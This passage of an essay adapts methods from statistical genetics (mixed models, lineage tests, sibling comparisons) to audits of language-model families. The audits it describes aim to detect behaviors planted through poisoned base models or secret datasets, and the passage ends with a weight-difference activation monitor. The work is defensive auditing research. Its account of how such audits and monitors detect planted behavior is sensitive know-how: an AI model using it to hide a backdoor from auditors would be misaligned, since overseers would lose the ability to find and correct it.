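The mixed model failed in another simulation, in which one of the two groups underwent a single large environmental shift. It reduced the weight of the difference between the groups, but not by enough, and false positives rose as the shift grew. Adding one component as a covariate brought false positives back under control because it removed that difference completely. AI developers can cause the same kind of shift when they train a whole family of models to refuse some category of request. An auditor who knows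 about such a change could add a covariate for it, but would lose any evidence in the difference between that family and the rest.

Schraiber and colleagues also tried the combination on real data from 18 species of fungi, in which earlier researchers had looked for pairs of genes whose activity evolved together. As Schraiber and colleagues added components to the equivalent of a mixed model, fewer pairs remained significant, but a larger share of those made proteins known to bind to each other. This suggests the components removed mostly false associations, although nobody knows which pairs truly evolved together.

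### Why the tested variant should be left out of the matrix

If an analyst includes the tested variant when calculating K, the random effect can absorb part of the variant's effect on the trait. In the extreme case, where K is calculated from that variant alone, u would be the variant count multiplied by a random number. It would then have the same form as xβ, and the analyst could not distinguish a real effect from inherited background.

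Geneticists call this problem proximal contamination. *A Fast and Powerful Empirical Bayes Method for Genome-Wide Association Studies* advises leaving out neighboring variants as well, because people tend to inherit them along with the tested variant. A common solution is to leave out the whole chromosome. The mouse study *Replication and discovery of musculoskeletal QTLs* recalculated the matrix for each chromosome without that chromosome's markers.

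*Disentangling Linkage and Population Structure in Association Mapping* (Lee and Lee, 2023) adds that markers elsewhere in the genome work as a correction because they predict who carries the tested variant, not because they explain the trait. Using enough markers removes most of the error, but some can remain if the prediction is not linear. By analogy, a relatedness matrix for AI models should help predict which models received the training under study.

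A relatedness matrix calculated from models' answers has the same circularity as an embedding, because the suspected behavior can affect those answers. An auditor with one suspect may have no known training intervention to leave out, but can leave out prompts on the suspected subject, much as geneticists leave out a chromosome when they calculate relatedness. Traces of the behavior can still remain in the other answers. A matrix based on documented lineage avoids the circularity because it doesn't use answers.

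### Predicting one suspect from its relatives

To test a single suspect, the auditor can drop the term xβ, fit the rest of the model without the suspect, and use the relatives to predict the suspect's behavior. The prediction and its variance are

prediction = m + cᵀV⁻¹(y − m)

variance = v − cᵀV⁻¹c

The list y contains the relatives' measured rates, and m is the rate expected before the auditor considers relatives. With covariates, m would differ between models. V is the covariance matrix of the relatives' rates, c lists the suspect's covariance with each relative, and v is the suspect's variance. The superscript T turns a column into a row. Multiplying by V⁻¹, the inverse of V, prevents several similar relatives from counting as independent evidence.

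Suppose that models in general show an odd behavior at an average rate of 0.20. The family and individual variances are both 0.01, so each model has a total variance of 0.02 and siblings have a covariance of 0.01. The suspect has a rate of 0.60 and its only measured sibling has a rate of 0.50. The calculation is

prediction = 0.20 + (0.01 / 0.02) × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.35

variance = 0.02 − 0.01² / 0.02 = 0.015.

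The prediction goes only halfway to the sibling's rate because half of the variation between models is specific to each model. The standard deviation is √0.015, or about 0.122, so the suspect is 0.25/0.122 ≈ 2.0 standard deviations above the prediction. Without the sibling, the auditor would have compared 0.60 with 0.20 and found a deviation of 0.40/0.141 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, chance would produce a deviation of at least 2.0 standard deviations in either direction about 4% of the time, and one of at least 2.8 about 0.5% of the time.

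More siblings with the same average rate make the behavior look more like a family trait:

| Siblings measured | Their average | Prediction | Standard deviation | Suspect's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 0.141 | 2.8 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.122 | 2.0 |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.112 | 1.6 |
| Nine | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.105 | 1.2 |

With unlimited siblings, the prediction would reach 0.50 and the deviation would fall to 1.0. The calculation moves gradually from a comparison with all models to a comparison within the family, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between them. Like any comparison with siblings, it would miss a behavior planted in the base model.

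The result also depends on variances that an auditor would have to estimate. If the family variance were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the prediction from one sibling would be 0.425 and the deviation only 1.3. An auditor with three families has far too few to estimate this variance reliably.

Biologists have measured how much relatives can improve predictions. In *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025) simulated two correlated traits on 1,000 evolutionary trees and predicted one from the other. Using each species' position on the tree as well made the variance of the errors 4 to 4.7 times smaller. A weakly correlated trait (r = 0.25) with the tree gave better predictions than a strongly correlated one (r = 0.75) without it. The advantage fell to 1.2 to 1.4 times for extinct species in trees with high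 extinction rates, because many of those species had no close living relatives. Predictions also become less certain as the distance to the nearest relatives grows. An auditor should likewise expect little from this method if the suspect model has no relatives in the collection.

### Testing humans against other primates

In *Evolutionary change in physiological phenotypes along the human lineage*, Vining and Nunn (2016) used this approach to test one suspect species, humans. They had data on 41 physiological traits, such as blood cell counts, from up to 50 primate species. For each trait, they fitted a model to the other primates, with body mass as a covariate, and predicted the human value from body mass and the evolutionary tree. They repeated the calculation across 100 possible trees because nobody knows the true one exactly.

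Because 41 tests would produce some false alarms, Vining and Nunn chose a threshold at which about 10% of the traits they flagged should be false discoveries. Humans stood out on eight traits. The human level of amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, was almost nine times the predicted level. After a second analysis that looked for abrupt shifts along the evolutionary tree, they reported strong evidence for five of the eight.

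Vining and Nunn also ran the same test on every other species, much as Arbabi and Kerschbaum treated each language model in turn as the suspect. Only humans were unusual in haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, but four other species were unusual in their level of monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Humans still had more unusual traits than other primates. Vining and Nunn also simulated traits that had not changed unusually fast in humans, to check that the position of humans on the tree was not causing false alarms. An auditor could copy every step, although no published audit of language models appears to have done so.

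The choice of covariates can affect whether a species stands out. A later study, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, reports that humans did not stand out in braincase volume when the researchers replaced the meaningful predictor with random numbers. When predicting brain size, the researchers also left out all hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives), not just modern humans. For the same reason, an auditor may need to leave out the suspect model's fine-tunes as well as the suspect. The fine-tunes could have inherited the planted behavior, and including them would raise the prediction and hide the deviation.

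### Documented lineage and weights

The simplest relatedness matrix for AI models comes from documented lineage. Tamura and colleagues took parent models from Hugging Face model cards and used them to predict which benchmark questions a model would answer correctly. In one method, they averaged the results of a model's known relatives. In another, they represented each model by a list of numbers, m, and added a penalty for differences between directly related models:

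penalty = ½ Σ Aᵤᵥ ‖mᵤ − mᵥ‖²

Aᵤᵥ is 1 if one model descends directly from the other by fine-tuning or merging, and 0 otherwise. This penalty uses relatives to inform the estimate for each model, as a mixed model does, although it isn't a mixed model itself. A merged model poses no difficulty because it can have a link to each parent.

In tests on 200 models of many kinds, the penalty method's predictions correlated at 0.579 with actual overall scores, compared with 0.256 for a method using only features such as architecture and size. Simple averaging reached 0.523, so most of the improvement came from knowing each model's relatives.

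How much ancestry helped depended on the task. Among 18 test models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, averaging relatives gave a correlation of 0.612 on multistep reasoning problems but only 0.175 on an instruction-following test. Tamura and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than reasoning. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that an auditor should estimate the family variance separately for each behavior, even with the same K.

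Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that developers document their base models voluntarily and nobody verifies what they report. A developer could maliciously omit the true parent or make an honest mistake.

Weights are harder to misreport. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees of seven or nine models from three base models, so they knew every parent. Linking the models with the most similar weights recovered every parent-child connection, although it didn't show which model was the parent. But this method needs access to the weights, which the owners of many commercial models keep secret. It also can't detect distillation from another family, such as the Llama model's training on DeepSeek-R1's responses.

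### PhyloLM and other output-based methods

If only answers are available, an auditor can estimate relatedness from them. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a measure of genetic similarity between populations. A prompt takes the place of a gene, and each possible continuation takes the place of a variant. A model counts as a population because it gives each continuation with some probability, just as a variant has some frequency in a population. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is

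S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

where P₁(a|g) is the probability that model 1 continues prompt g with a, and each sum covers all prompts and continuations. For example, if model 1 continues a single prompt with "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, and model 2 chooses each half the time, S is 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.86. Identical models score 1.

Yax and colleagues estimated the probabilities by having each model continue each of 128 short extracts from mathematics or code 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently. They then converted S to a distance, −log S, and drew a tree using neighbor joining, a standard method in biology.

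The study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For a strict test, Yax and colleagues chose nine models from the Mistral family whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. They gave the method only the five models at the tips of the family tree. It recovered the true branching pattern exactly when it used the mathematics prompts. With the code prompts, it still got the branching right but misplaced the root.

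Yax and colleagues used only the tips of the tree because their tree-drawing method, neighbor joining, assumes that common ancestors are extinct. That is usually true in biology, but Mistral 7B is still available alongside its descendants. Neighbor joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, so it would draw Mistral 7B as a relative of its own fine-tunes rather than their ancestor. This is a problem for the tree more than for the similarities. An auditor could put the similarities, S, directly into a mixed model, because S is a cosine and a table of cosines is always a valid covariance matrix, though Yax and colleagues did not try this.

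Yax and colleagues found that the similarities between models predict behavior. They trained a predictor of benchmark scores on all model families but one, then tested it on the remaining one. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68. Some of the similarity may not come from descent. The method clearly separated the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families, but it placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, probably because their developers had all used versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Such a grouping would be an error in a family tree, but it would help an auditor who wants to predict behavior. Chat services can distort the measurements by adding hidden text to each prompt, so the researchers analyzed most closed models separately.

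Later methods address some of these problems. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from models' responses. Without using release dates, it generally recovered the order in which models appeared, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. It places the root at the tree's midpoint by convention, so the root's position is not evidence about which model came first.

Ogawa and colleagues tried to find which model descends from which without looking at weights. Their method needs the probability that a model assigns to a given text, which some services provide. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later fine-tunes tend to inherit that increase. If model m assigns a higher probability than model f to the examples from one task, and the two assign about equal probabilities to the examples from all other tasks, f is probably m's parent.

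The table shows how often each method identified the right parent across the 25 trees. In a tree of seven models, random guessing would be right about one time in six.

| Method | Using the actual training examples | Using similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ogawa and colleagues' main method | 74% | 56% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62% | 51% |
| Calling every model a child of the base model | 32% | 32% |

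Both methods were given the identity of the base model. The new method also needed a list of every task used in fine-tuning, which would omit a secret training dataset. It assumes that the collection includes every intermediate model, and it excludes merged models. An auditor who only needs a relatedness matrix doesn't need to know the direction of descent, because the similarity between two models is the same whichever one is the parent.

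The three sources of relatedness therefore have different weaknesses:

| Source | What the auditor needs | What it can miss | Can a planted behavior affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented lineage | Accurate records | Undeclared parents, distillation and shared training text | No, unless someone falsifies the records |
| Weight similarity | Weights of comparable models | Distillation and shared training text | Yes |
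| Output similarity | Answers to the same prompts | Relationships that the prompts don't reveal | Yes, often strongly |

An auditor could calculate the suspect model's deviation with each available relatedness matrix. If the suspect stands out when the matrix is based on documented lineage but not when it is based on output similarity, the suspect may have learned from an undeclared source, or its planted behavior may have distorted the output-similarity matrix.

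### A model's peculiarities and its family's

A recent study by Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), *Machine individuality*, shows what happens when a mixed model has no relatedness term. They asked ten open-weight models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which produced about 74.9 million usable ratings. For each scale, they split a rating into an overall average and four varying parts:

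yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here yᵢⱼₖ is the rating that model j gave word i on attempt k, and μ is the average of all ratings. The term τᵢ is the models' shared opinion of word i, and βⱼ is model j's tendency to rate everything high or low. The term ιᵢⱼ is model j's particular opinion of word i, and εᵢⱼₖ is the random variation between attempts. Repeated attempts are essential because one rating per word is not enough to separate a stable opinion from chance.

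On average, shared opinion accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the part specific to each combination of model and word accounted for 16.9%. The specific part ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. To check that the method was not producing this part, Kriegmair and Wulff ran the same analysis on simulated ratings that lacked it, and the analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to it. Language models therefore have stable, detailed differences that a general tendency to rate high or low can't explain.

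These differences need not be unique to one model. Kriegmair and Wulff assumed that the values of ιᵢⱼ were independent, but their sample contained two Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. If both Qwen3 models rated a word unusually high for a reason they had in common, the analysis would have counted this as two separate peculiarities. A fuller model would divide the term in two:

ιᵢⱼ = family's opinion of the word + model's own opinion of the word

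or, more generally, let the values for related models vary together according to a relatedness matrix.

In a second test, Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's peculiarities on one scale from its peculiarities on the other 13, then tried the same prediction using other models' peculiarities. A model's own data explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variation as other models' data did on average. But the ratio could fall in this range even if a model's sibling predicted its peculiarities almost as well as the model's own data did, because the average covers nine other models, of which at most one is a sibling. For example, if a model's own data explained 40% of the variation, its sibling's data 38%, and each of the other eight models' data 10%, the average for the other models would be about 13% and the ratio would be 3.05.

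Adding a relatedness term to this dataset would help only a little, because just two of the 45 pairs formed by the ten models contain members of the same family. The other six models have no sibling in the sample, so no calculation could separate the opinions specific to each model from those it shares with its family. An auditor who wants to separate them should collect several fine-tunes from each of many base models, even if that means asking each fine-tune about far fewer words.

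## When a trait never separates from its lineage

Even a large collection of models may not reveal what causes a behavior. If every member of one family shows the behavior and no other model does, the cause could be anything the family's members share. Geneticists who study bacteria face this problem far more often than those who study humans.

### How bacteria inherit

Human reproduction mixes two parents' DNA in every generation, so variants far apart on the genome soon stop occurring together. A bacterium instead copies its whole genome and divides. If a harmless mutation and a useful one arise in the same cell, its descendants usually inherit both, even if the mutations are far apart on the chromosome. Geneticists call this tendency of variants to occur together linkage disequilibrium, or linkage for short.

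In *Identifying lineage effects when controlling for population structure improves power*, Earle, Wu and colleagues (2015) found that ten principal components explained 70% to 93% of the genetic variation in each of four bacterial species, compared with 27% for human chromosome 1.

Fine-tuning resembles bacterial division because each new model starts as a full copy of its parent's weights. Bacteria can also acquire genes from cells other than their parent, often on plasmids (small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome). Merging does something similar for models. *Model Merging* (2026) describes combining a version of Mistral 7B specialized in English mathematics with versions fine-tuned for other languages, including Romanian and Japanese. The merged models scored 10% to 20% higher than either parent on translated math problems.

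Gene transfer usually gives a bacterium a few distinct genes, whereas averaging two models changes nearly all their weights. Averaging also requires models of the same architecture and size, so it mostly moves traits between branches of one family. Distillation can also move traits between families.

The analogy with bacteria also weakens when developers train a model. Mutations typically change a few positions at a time, without regard to what the bacterium needs, whereas fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once in a direction the developer chose. A genetic variant is therefore better compared to a whole training intervention than to a single weight.

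Laufer and colleagues found signs of this direction in models' declared tasks. When a fine-tune's task differed from its parent's, the change followed a single ordering of tasks 95% of the time. Random changes would have done so only about half the time.

### Fifty variants with one pattern

Suppose a geneticist has 400 bacteria, 100 of them from one lineage. All 100 resist an antibiotic and carry 50 variants that the other 300 lack. None of the 300 is resistant. The geneticist fits the equation

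resistance = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀ + error

where each x is 1 if a bacterium carries that variant and 0 if it doesn't. All 50 variants have the same pattern of ones and zeros, so the data determine only the sum of their effects, which is 1. One variant could supply the whole effect, or each could supply 0.02. Testing them one at a time doesn't help, because every variant gives the same chi-squared value of 400.

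Correcting with a covariate for membership of the lineage would remove the signal altogether. The covariate would have the same pattern as the variants, so subtracting what it predicts leaves zero for every variant in every bacterium, and the estimated effect becomes 0/0. A mixed model doesn't remove the signal completely, but it gives the comparison between lineages very little weight. With the variances from the earlier twelve-model example, a difference between a family of 100 and the rest would get about one hundredth of the weight of a difference between siblings.

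Adding more members of the same lineage only repeats the pattern. A member that had lost a variant and was still resistant would be more useful, because it would make that variant a less likely cause.

An auditor faces the same difficulty with a family of models fine-tuned from one base model. They all inherit the effects of everything the developer did to the base model, including the choice of training text and each stage of post-training. If none of them has lost the behavior, comparing them can't show which of these steps produced it.

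### Testing variants and lineages separately

Earle and colleagues developed a method that keeps the evidence about lineages. They first test each variant with a mixed model. They then examine the model's random effect, u, which most analysts ignore, and divide it among the principal components:

u = T₁g₁ + T₂g₂ + … + Tₙgₙ

Tⱼ lists each bacterium's position on component j, and gⱼ is the component's effect on the trait. If mⱼ is the estimate of gⱼ and Sⱼ is its variance, the test statistic is

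wⱼ = mⱼ² / Sⱼ

which follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the component has no effect. The leading components tended to match major branches of the bacterial family tree, so a significant result suggests a lineage effect. This is an association that an analyst can assign to a whole line of descent but not to one variant within it. The team also assigned each variant to the component it correlated with most, which gave a list of candidates for each lineage.

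Resistance to the antibiotic fusidic acid in *Staphylococcus aureus* shows why the second test is useful. Some bacteria resist the drug because they carry the gene fusC, while others have changes in the gene fusA that make them resistant. Resistance from fusC appeared in only two strains, and the fusA changes were rare and scattered across lineages. The table gives the p-value for each.

| Cause of resistance | No correction | Mixed model |
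|---|---|---|
| fusC | 10⁻¹²² | 10⁻³⁹ |
| fusA | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁵⁷ |

The correction moved fusA above fusC in the ranking, even though fusA explained only half as much of the resistance. The lineage test recovered the missing evidence by identifying lineage components associated with resistance (p = 10⁻⁷⁰). Within those lineages, the strongest associations were in a short stretch of DNA, and the top result was in the gene next to fusC.

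The gene fusC remained significant after correction because its effect is so strong. In simulations, Earle and colleagues used variants that raised the chance of a trait from 25% to 50%. Correction made 59% of these variants lose significance in *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and 99% in *Escherichia coli*. Testing lineages raised the power to detect an association by a factor of 2.5 in *M. tuberculosis* and 22 in *E. coli*, but it identified only a lineage, not the variant responsible. But correction also reduced false detections by a factor of 30 to 3,600, depending on the species.

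The team then ran 26 association studies on 3,144 bacterial samples from four species, covering resistance to 17 drugs. In 25 of the studies, the top result was a known cause of resistance or a region physically linked to one. This success rate probably overstates what an auditor could expect. Resistance evolves repeatedly because antibiotics kill so many susceptible bacteria, and it had arisen more than 20 times per drug in the tuberculosis samples. A behavior planted once, in one base model, would have only a single origin.

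Some misleading results also remained after the correction. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, so resistance to one often accompanies resistance to another. Variants in the gene rpoB, which cause resistance to rifampicin, were still strongly associated with resistance to two other drugs. Developers also often use certain datasets together, so an analysis of models could attribute one dataset's effect to another.

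### Errors and power in simulated bacteria

*Benchmarking bacterial genome-wide association study methods using simulated genomes and phenotypes* (Saber and Shapiro, 2020) tested several methods on simulated bacteria, because nobody knows every cause of a real trait. In the simulation, 16 of 100,000 variants caused the trait. The table gives results for 3,000 genomes with low linkage. Power is the share of real causes that a method found, and precision is the share of its detections that were real causes.

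| Correction | Power | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison within clusters of at most 2 genomes | 56% | 57% |
| Comparison within clusters of up to 100 genomes | 75% | 38% |
| 4 components | 79% | 23% |
| 30 components | 73% | 45% |

Stricter correction generally improved precision and reduced power. With high linkage, the best method was an elastic net, a form of regression that considers all the variants together. Its median precision was still only about 8%, at a power of about 75%. That works out to roughly 12 real causes among 150 detections. The 138 false detections are only 0.14% of the harmless variants, so most detections can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low.

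When one mixed-model program calculated its relatedness matrix from the variants, its precision fell from 36% at low linkage to less than 0.1% at high linkage. It did much better with the true family tree, but an analyst of real bacteria would have to estimate that tree. The simulated trait depended entirely on genetics, so real traits would probably be harder.

Real data show that comparing bacteria within clusters may not be enough. The inflation factor would be 1 without inflation. In *Comprehensive Identification of Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms Associated with Beta-lactam Resistance*, a study of pneumococcus, comparing within clusters reduced it from 80.16 to 2.56 in one collection and from 13.18 to 3.76 in another.

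### When a trait appears more than once

Evidence linking a variant to a trait is much stronger if the two appear together in several unrelated lines. *Hogwash* (Saund and Snitkin, 2020) illustrates this with two family trees of 12 bacteria, in which all four resistant bacteria carry a variant that the other eight lack. In the first tree, resistance arose once and the four inherited it from a common ancestor, while in the second it arose four times. An ordinary table of carriers and non-carriers would be identical for both trees, although only the second contains four separate events.

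Schraiber and colleagues use the term phylogenetic pseudoreplication for mistaking similarity from shared history for similarity from independent events. To avoid this error, one of the methods in Saund and Snitkin's software reconstructs where on the tree each variant arose. It then repeatedly places those events at random, with longer branches more likely to receive one, and counts how often as many fall on branches with the trait as in the reconstruction. If such branches make up 20% of the tree's total length, a single event has a 20% chance of falling on one, but the chance that four independent events all do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

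This approach can't help with a trait that arose only once, and the software discards such variants. It also depends on an accurate history. Balogun, Mancuso and Lieberman (2026), in *High-precision binary trait association on phylogenetic trees*, warn that later losses and transfers between lineages can hide ancient events. Their own method simulates two traits separately along the tree to estimate how often they would occur together by chance.

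A trait that appears in different model families may not have arisen independently in each, because their developers may have used the same dataset or distilled the same teacher. An intervention and a behavior may also appear together repeatedly without one causing the other, because developers choose how to change their models. For example, developers who add a dataset about medical advice may usually add one about refusing dangerous requests, and only the second may cause the behavior.

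### Reporting a lineage effect

These results suggest a rule for audits, though it is inferred from bacterial genetics. If a behavior occurs throughout one family and nowhere else, the auditor should report as a finding that the family carries the trait, and look for the same intervention in unrelated families before naming a cause.

The first finding is useful by itself. Earle and colleagues point out that doctors can predict a bacterium's traits from its strain without knowing which gene is responsible. A company choosing a model could likewise expect a new fine-tune from the same family to show the behavior. This doesn't clear the developer, because a poisoned base model would produce the same pattern.

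A match between a behavior and a lineage also doesn't prove that the models inherited the behavior. Earle and colleagues caution that lineage tests are more vulnerable than tests of single variants to differences in environment and sampling. If the auditor reached every member of one family through the same service, a hidden system prompt could make the behavior look like a family trait.

In the twelve-model example, the auditor could report that family A shows the odd behavior at a rate of 0.60, compared with 0.20 in the other two families. If the auditor suspects a dataset that family A's developer used on the base model, they could train copies of models B and C on that dataset and other copies on an ordinary dataset of the same size. If the behavior increased only in the copies trained on the suspected dataset, this would be good evidence that the dataset can cause the behavior. It would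 not prove that the dataset did so in family A, where something else could have had the same effect.

A negative result would be harder to interpret because a dataset's effect can depend on the base model. For instance, number sequences from a biased teacher model affect a student model much more when both started from the same model. If possible, the auditor should also retrain family A's base model without the suspected dataset.

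### When different genes have different family trees

A study of *Borrelia burgdorferi*, the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, shows another limit of correcting for ancestry. In *Whole genome sequencing of Borrelia burgdorferi isolates reveals linked clusters*, Lemieux, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyzed samples from 299 patients to learn why some infections spread from the tick bite to other parts of the body, including other areas of skin. They drew one family tree from the core genome, which nearly all the bacteria share, and another from the accessory genes, which only some carry, mostly on plasmids. Both trees had the same bacteria in each small group, but they differed in how the major groups were related, probably because core and accessory genes had recombined long ago.

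The study also contains a real example of the fifty-variant problem. OspC type A bacteria spread more often and shared about 75 strongly linked genetic elements. After correction for ancestry, only a handful of weak associations remained. The team used Earle and colleagues' lineage test and found one component associated with spreading (p = 0.02), but this is weak evidence because they considered at least ten components. They concluded that a larger sample might not separate the linked genes and that biologists would need to alter the genes experimentally.

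Even the lineage's effect varied by place. In the United States, 51.4% of infections from the broader group that includes type A had spread, compared with 23.1% in Slovenia. Most of the Slovenian bacteria in that group belonged to a different type, so grouping them together hid a difference that may have affected how often infections spread.

Because the trees disagree, a single relatedness score can be wrong for some traits. *Bacterial genome-wide association studies* describes mixed models that calculate relatedness from the core genome alone. In *Borrelia*, such a score could misrepresent the history of a trait that depends on accessory genes.

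Merged AI models raise the same concern. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, proposed a score based on how two models' weights differ from those of their common base:

kinship = similarity(θ₁ − θ₀, θ₂ − θ₀)

θ₀ is the base model's weights, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two later models, and the similarity can be a correlation or a cosine. The score was meant to help developers choose models to merge. Merging pairs with higher kinship tended to change performance less, but the score predicted less reliably whether performance would rise or fall.

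Suppose two fine-tunes have weight changes of equal size that point in unrelated directions, so their cosine is 0. A model made by averaging their weights has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each parent. The averaged model might have one parent's political opinions and the other's skill at mathematics, but a statistical mixed model using this cosine would give both parents equal weight when predicting either trait.

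An auditor could instead use several relatedness matrices, perhaps one for each group of layers or each subject of prompts, and estimate how well each explains a behavior. This would require a varied collection of merged models, because the auditor can't tell which matrix matters if all the matrices give nearly the same scores. The problem could also become more common. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network, and dividing them into separate families would then make little sense.

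## Comparing a model with its parent and siblings

Most of the corrections described so far depend on an estimate of ancestry, which can be wrong. Geneticists can avoid the estimate by comparing people within a family, because full siblings have the same ancestors. An auditor can similarly compare a suspect model with its parent and siblings. But family studies also rely on children inheriting variants at random, and fine-tuning has no equivalent.

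### Transmission from parent to child

A parent who carries one copy of a variant has a one-in-two chance of passing it to each child. The copy of the gene that the parent doesn't pass on can serve as a control, because it comes from the same person, with the same ancestry and home.

Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, explain how geneticists use this control. For each child, they count the copies of a variant that the parents transmitted, T, and the copies that the parents carried but did not transmit, U. They then fit

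trait = a + b₁T + b₂U + error

and take b₁ − b₂ as the variant's direct effect, meaning its effect on the person who carries it. Suppose each copy of a variant adds 1 centimeter to height, and is also a clue to ancestry that goes with 3 extra centimeters for other reasons. The slope is then 4 for transmitted copies and 3 for untransmitted copies, and the difference is the true effect of 1 centimeter. In the chopsticks example, the two slopes would be equal and the difference would be zero.

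Geneticists can also compare siblings. If F stands for everything that siblings have in common, such as ancestry and upbringing, the trait of sibling i is

yᵢ = F + αgᵢ + εᵢ

where gᵢ is the sibling's number of copies and α is the direct effect. Subtracting one sibling from the other gives

y₁ − y₂ = α(g₁ − g₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

F drops out, so it doesn't have to be measured. But the effective sample is smaller, because siblings with the same number of copies don't help estimate α.

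Children also inherit a given variant independently of most of the parent's other variants. Suppose a mother has one copy of a harmless variant on chromosome 1 and one copy of a variant on chromosome 7 that makes people taller. Her children who inherit the harmless variant are no more likely than their siblings to inherit the height variant. An ordinary association study could wrongly link the harmless variant to height if both variants were common in the same population.

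Family studies give smaller estimates than ordinary studies for some traits, especially social and behavioral ones. Veller and Coop think inadequate correction for stratification is probably part of the reason. Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home the parents provide, which would raise the ordinary estimates.

### Confounding that remains within families

Family studies can still confuse variants on the same chromosome, because a child often inherits them together. Veller and Coop show that the estimated effect of a variant is approximately

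effect of nearby variants + (2/H) × Σ (1 − 2c)(D − D̃)α

Here H is the share of parents with exactly one copy of the tested variant. The sum covers more distant variants that affect the trait. For each one, α is its effect and c is the chance that recombination in a parent separates it from the tested variant. If the two are on different chromosomes, c is ½ and the term is zero. If c is 0.1, 80% of the term remains.

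D measures how often the two variants occur together on the DNA a person inherited from one parent. D̃ measures how often one variant comes from the mother and the other from the father. Two completely separate populations produce equal values of D and D̃, so this kind of stratification does not bias a family study at all. Veller and Coop describe several processes that make the values unequal:

- **Choice of partner.** Tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which brings variants for height together. In an ordinary study this could inflate the estimated effects on height by about 25%. In a family study it initially lowers the estimates, then the bias fades over the generations. If people stop choosing partners by height, the family estimates temporarily become too high.
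- **Mixing of populations.** After two populations mix, long stretches of chromosome from each one survive for many generations. A family study can attribute the effect of one variant to another on the same stretch.
- **Selection on the trait.** If people of average height have more children, combinations of variants that cancel out become more common. Veller and Coop calculate that this makes ordinary studies underestimate effects on height by 2.7% or more, and family studies by about 0.2%.

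The remaining bias is usually small for a single variant in humans, but because of it, Veller and Coop advise interpreting a family estimate as the effect of inheriting a large piece of chromosome, not a single variant.

Siblings can also influence each other. If a change of 1 in one sibling's trait changes the other's by β, a sibling study estimates α/(1 + β) instead of the true effect α. With β at 0.25, a true effect of 1 would appear to be 0.8. Recruitment can also make inheritance non-random among the participants, if people are more likely to join a study because of a trait that their genes affect.

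A family comparison also can't correct a mistake made earlier in the analysis. Veller and Coop give the example of a genetic score for height built from the GIANT study, in which stratification exaggerated the effects of variants common in northern Europe. Among African American siblings, the one with the higher score would tend to have more European ancestry, and therefore lighter skin. A researcher could wrongly conclude that height and skin color are causally linked. An auditor could make a similar mistake by using a confounded comparison of model families to choose prompts, then comparing siblings on those prompts.

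### Fine-tuning has no coin toss

Subtracting the parent from a fine-tuned model removes what the two have in common, as subtracting a sibling does in genetics. But the remaining difference isn't random, because the developer decides what to change in the parent. It contains the effects of everything the developer did, including the choice of data, the training method and any accidents.

Suppose a parent shows an odd behavior at a rate of 0.20 and the suspect at 0.40. The increase of 0.20 could come from a secret dataset or be a side effect of ordinary instruction training. Comparing the suspect with its siblings can help separate these explanations, as such a comparison did for the drop in mathematics scores among Yang and Chen's variants.

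The comparison with siblings doesn't even use the parent's rate:

(suspect − parent) − (sibling average − parent) = suspect − sibling average.

The parent is still useful because it shows which models changed. Without it, an auditor who saw a suspect at 0.40 and siblings at 0.20 couldn't tell whether the suspect had acquired the behavior or the siblings had lost it.

The limits that Veller and Coop describe have rough counterparts in AI, though these are inferred by analogy. Comparing siblings can't separate datasets that a developer always uses together, much as it can't separate variants on one chromosome. If a developer trained a sibling on the suspect's outputs, the sibling may have picked up some of the suspect's behavior, which would shrink the difference between them. Developers may also publish only the fine-tunes that pass their tests, so the siblings an auditor can find may not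 be typical.

A researcher who can train models can restore random assignment by copying one parent and choosing at random which copies to train on a dataset. An auditor who receives a finished model usually can't do this, because the suspicious training has already happened and its data may be secret.

### Subtracting a known parent

Subtraction works well when the auditor has the right parent. Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) subtracted the base model's weights from a fine-tune's and found the directions in which the difference was largest. They then monitored the fine-tune's activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The monitor raised an alarm if the activations aligned with one of these directions more strongly than they had in ordinary conversations.

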